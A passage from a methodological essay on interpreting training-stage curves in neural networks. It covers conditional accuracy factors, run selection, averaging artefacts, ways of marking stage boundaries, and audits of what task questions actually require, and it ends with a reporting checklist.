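Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Among the answers that meet the first condition, the model is always right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. At the earlier checkpoint, 80 easy and 20 hard questions meet the condition, so the second factor is

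(80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.78

At the later checkpoint, all 200 questions meet it, and the factor is

(100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.60

Accuracy has risen from 39% to 60%, the first factor has doubled, and the second has fallen by 18 points. On the logarithmic scale, the second factor's share of the improvement is −61%, but the model has not become worse at either kind of question. Conversely, a factor can rise without any learning if easy questions enter the pool later than hard ones.

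One can check this by computing the factor separately for easy and hard questions and combining the results with fixed weights. With equal weights, the combined factor is 0.60 at both checkpoints. This method uses more of the data than keeping only the questions that met the condition at both checkpoints. But it requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the run under study, such as the share of other runs that answer the question correctly. Differences in difficulty within each group can still shift the result.

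### Which runs the chart shows

For each task and number of potions, Saha and colleagues trained 54 models, using three random seeds and 18 combinations of settings. For the main figures, they chose the run that converged earliest for each seed. In the task with the withheld potions, only about 7% of the runs reached the last stage within 1,000 epochs. That is about four runs, so the three on the chart are most of the successes. In the other two tasks, the share of runs that reached the last stage varied with the number of potions:

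| Task | Two potions | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a sequence of potions | 30% | 48% | 70% | 30% |
| Infer one potion's effect from sequences | 100% | 44% | 30% | 13% |

These percentages pool runs with different settings and seeds, so they don't give the chance of success under any one setting. Some failed runs might have succeeded with more time. But the published epochs come from the fastest runs, and a typical run would take longer or never finish.

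Saha and colleagues argue that the failed runs mostly support their account. Every run completed the first stage, in which the model learns to name stones from the puzzle, and the failed runs they plotted as representative generally followed the same sequence but stalled before the end. If the other failed runs did the same, selecting only successful runs affects the timing and the success rate more than the order of the stages.

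The exception is the task of inferring one potion's effect from sequences of five. In the failed runs on this task, the exact-stone factor rose before the factor for the four stones that the potion could lead to. Further measurements showed that the model's wrong answers all had a possible reward, but that it couldn't pick out the right stone from those with such a reward. Saha and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in a poor solution based on rewards.

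This reversal may also come from the chain. The four stones that the potion can lead to are again the half of the cube without the starting stone. If a model guessed evenly among all stones with a possible reward, its factors would be about 46% for the correct half, where chance is 50%, and about 59% for the exact stone, where chance is 25%. The later factor would therefore seem to rise first, although the model had only learned which rewards are possible.

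Three runs also give only a rough idea of how often something happens. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on small arithmetic tasks. Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen questions after the model already answers its training questions correctly. On one task, none of three runs succeeded in an initial test, but three of ten did in a larger one. If 30% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about a third of the time.

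Ootani also found that changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the rounding of the calculations, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds but did not detectably change the overall success rate. Anyone who compared only one pair of runs might have concluded that the number of threads determines whether the model learns.

Some experiments are less sensitive. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that, across ten combinations of settings with five seeds each, the time to the jump typically had a standard deviation of 8% of its mean. The largest value, 18%, occurred close to the boundary where chance can decide whether a run jumps within the time limit. A few runs may therefore be enough when nearly all of them succeed, but they are not enough when the success rate is 7%.

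### What averaging does to the curves

Averaging runs that jump at different times, as Ma's did, gives a slow rise that no single run had. Averaging can also hide the order in which runs learn two components. In one of Ootani's experiments, ten runs jumped at epochs ranging from about 320 to 760. Suppose every run in such an experiment masters one component 50 epochs before the other. If the runs start to improve at times spread evenly over 440 epochs, the two average curves rise together for 390 epochs, which looks like parallel learning.

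With only a few runs, the average accuracy curve can show stages that no single run had. If three runs jump from 0% to 100% at epochs 100, 200 and 300, their average has plateaus at 33% and 67%, which a reader might mistake for two partial skills.

It is safer to plot the runs separately and count how many show each order. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) does this because its runs are individually stable but settle at different points, so an average with error bars would make them look erratic. Aligning the runs at a chosen accuracy, as Ma did, keeps the jump sharp in the average but hides how much its timing varied.

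### Where a stage begins

Most researchers set the boundaries of stages by eye. Saha and colleagues define a stage as a stretch of training in which overall accuracy rises and then plateaus, then use the factors to describe it. In the task with the withheld potions, their second and third stages overlap by 20 epochs. Stages can legitimately overlap because two components can rise at once, but another reader might draw the boundaries elsewhere. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, also picks out abrupt improvements by hand because identifying them is "somewhat subjective".

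A threshold is easier to reproduce. In experiments that kept some of the network's layers fixed during training, Saha and colleagues counted a stage as complete at the first epoch when its component reached 95% and stayed there for a short window. This rule defines when each stage ends but not when it begins, and the order of the stages can depend on the threshold. Suppose one component climbs to 90% by epoch 100 but takes until epoch 400 to reach 95%, while another jumps from 10% to 100% at epoch 200. The first component finishes before the other with a threshold of 80%, but after it with a threshold of 95%.

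Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, tried to find stage boundaries automatically with a hidden Markov model, which treats a run as a sequence of unobserved states. Each state has its own typical measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. They calculated 14 statistics of the network's weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, and fitted the model to 40 runs per task. They chose the number of states using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra states.

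They also tried the same method with a single statistic, the overall size of the weights, and a clustering method that ignores the order of the checkpoints. The number of states differed widely:

| Task | 14 statistics | One statistic | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Finding 3 relevant bits among 40 | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| Recognising objects in pictures | 5 | 10 | 16 |
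| Recognising handwritten digits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Hu and colleagues allowed at most sixteen states, and they prefer the full model partly because a few states are easier to interpret. But the number of stages in a run depends on the researchers' choices as well as the data. Fitting the full model also gave five states for the runs on pictures of objects, although learning there was smooth, so a boundary between states is not evidence of a jump.

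van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. They used five states throughout so that they could compare the sizes. In the smallest models, the state changed at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 out of 143,000. Such even spacing is what one might expect if the method were cutting a gradual drift into pieces. The states were still useful for spotting unusual runs. Two runs of the largest model left the normal sequence long before their accuracy fell.

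States from separate fits may not correspond, which makes runs hard to compare. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) avoided this by fitting one model to runs that received the same training text in different orders. The runs went through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each. These states describe the weights, so linking them to sub-skills would require separate evidence.

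Whatever the method, it helps to choose the rule for marking stages before looking at the curves, then repeat the analysis with another reasonable rule. If the order of the stages changes, the chart doesn't support a claim about that order.

### What a stage's name claims

Names can also overstate a result, as "phase transition" does when the only evidence is a steep curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that the term is useful only with a measurable statistic that is small before the change and large after it, and that changes more sharply as the network, the data or the amount of computation grows. The statistic should also relate to the mechanism, not just to the final accuracy.

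A more specific name, such as "learning to combine two facts", can be wrong because the questions behind it don't require that ability. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, checked this for a task with four levels of difficulty. The answer is the sign of a weighted sum of ten terms, each either 1 or −1:

- three terms with weight 4, which depend on one hidden factor each
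- three terms with weight 2, which are products of two factors
- three terms with weight 1, which are products of three factors
- one term with weight 1.5, which is a product of four factors

A question belongs to the first level at which the terms so far settle the sign, whatever the remaining terms are. (Zhang and Liu call these levels stages, but they sort the questions by difficulty and not the training by time.) They went through all 1,024 combinations of factors and calculated the best possible accuracy for someone who knows a question's level but has information only up to a certain level:

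| Level of the question | Level 1 only | Levels 1–2 | Levels 1–3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first-level terms alone give the right sign for every level-2 question. They add up to 4 or −4, which the later terms could outweigh. Adding the second-level terms determines the answer only if their sum has the same sign, because otherwise the subtotal is just 2 or −2. Similarly, the first two levels are enough for every level-3 question. Only level-4 questions require information from their own level.

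A model could thus score 100% on level 2 without combining any factors, and it would be wrong to call this "learning relations between two factors". In one of Zhang and Liu's experiments, the four levels made up 10%, 15%, 25% and 50% of the questions. A model that read the three first-level terms without error and answered with their majority would have an overall accuracy of about 69%. Networks trained with the three main methods scored between 62% and 64%, so their overall accuracy doesn't show that they learned any relation between factors.

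These networks were close to 50% accurate on level 4. When Zhang and Liu froze the weights on irrelevant inputs at their starting values throughout training, accuracy on that level rose to about 70%. They caution that they haven't yet tested whether these networks need the fourth-level input. The audit shows what information could be enough for an answer, but not what a network computes.

A similar audit is possible for Alchemy. In the task of following a sequence of potions, the condition "names a reachable stone" is a weaker test than it sounds. Saha and colleagues note that the reachable stones are the same for two and four potions, and for three and five. Each potion moves the reward by one level, so after an odd number of potions, a stone that started at +15 or −1 must be at +1 or −3. The four stones with those rewards are exactly the reachable ones. After an even number, the reachable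 stones are the other three in the starting stone's own reward group, here +15 and −1.

A model could therefore reach 100% on this component by using the rewards and whether the number of potions is odd or even, without knowing what any potion does. It is unknown whether the trained model does this, but hiding the rewards in this task would help to find out. Until then, the result supports saying that the model restricts its answers to reachable stones, but not that it has learned to follow the potions.

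### A checklist for reporting a factorisation

- Define every condition, explain why it matters for the task, and state whether you chose it before or after seeing the curves.
- Give the counts and chance level behind each factor, and leave out factors with too few answers to estimate.
- Report how many wrong answers meet each condition, and compare this with random groups of the same size.
- Try at least one other chain, or publish the counts for kinds of answer that don't overlap.
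- Recompute the conditional factors with a fixed mix of easy and hard questions.
- State how many runs you trained, how many reached each stage, and how you chose the ones on the chart. Show some that failed.
- Plot individual runs, and count how many have the order you describe.
- Give the rule for the boundaries of stages, and the result under a second rule.
- Name each stage after what the answers show, and work out the least a model would need to know to produce them.
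- Describe a component as the cause of a jump only if you have intervened during training or retrained the model to test it.
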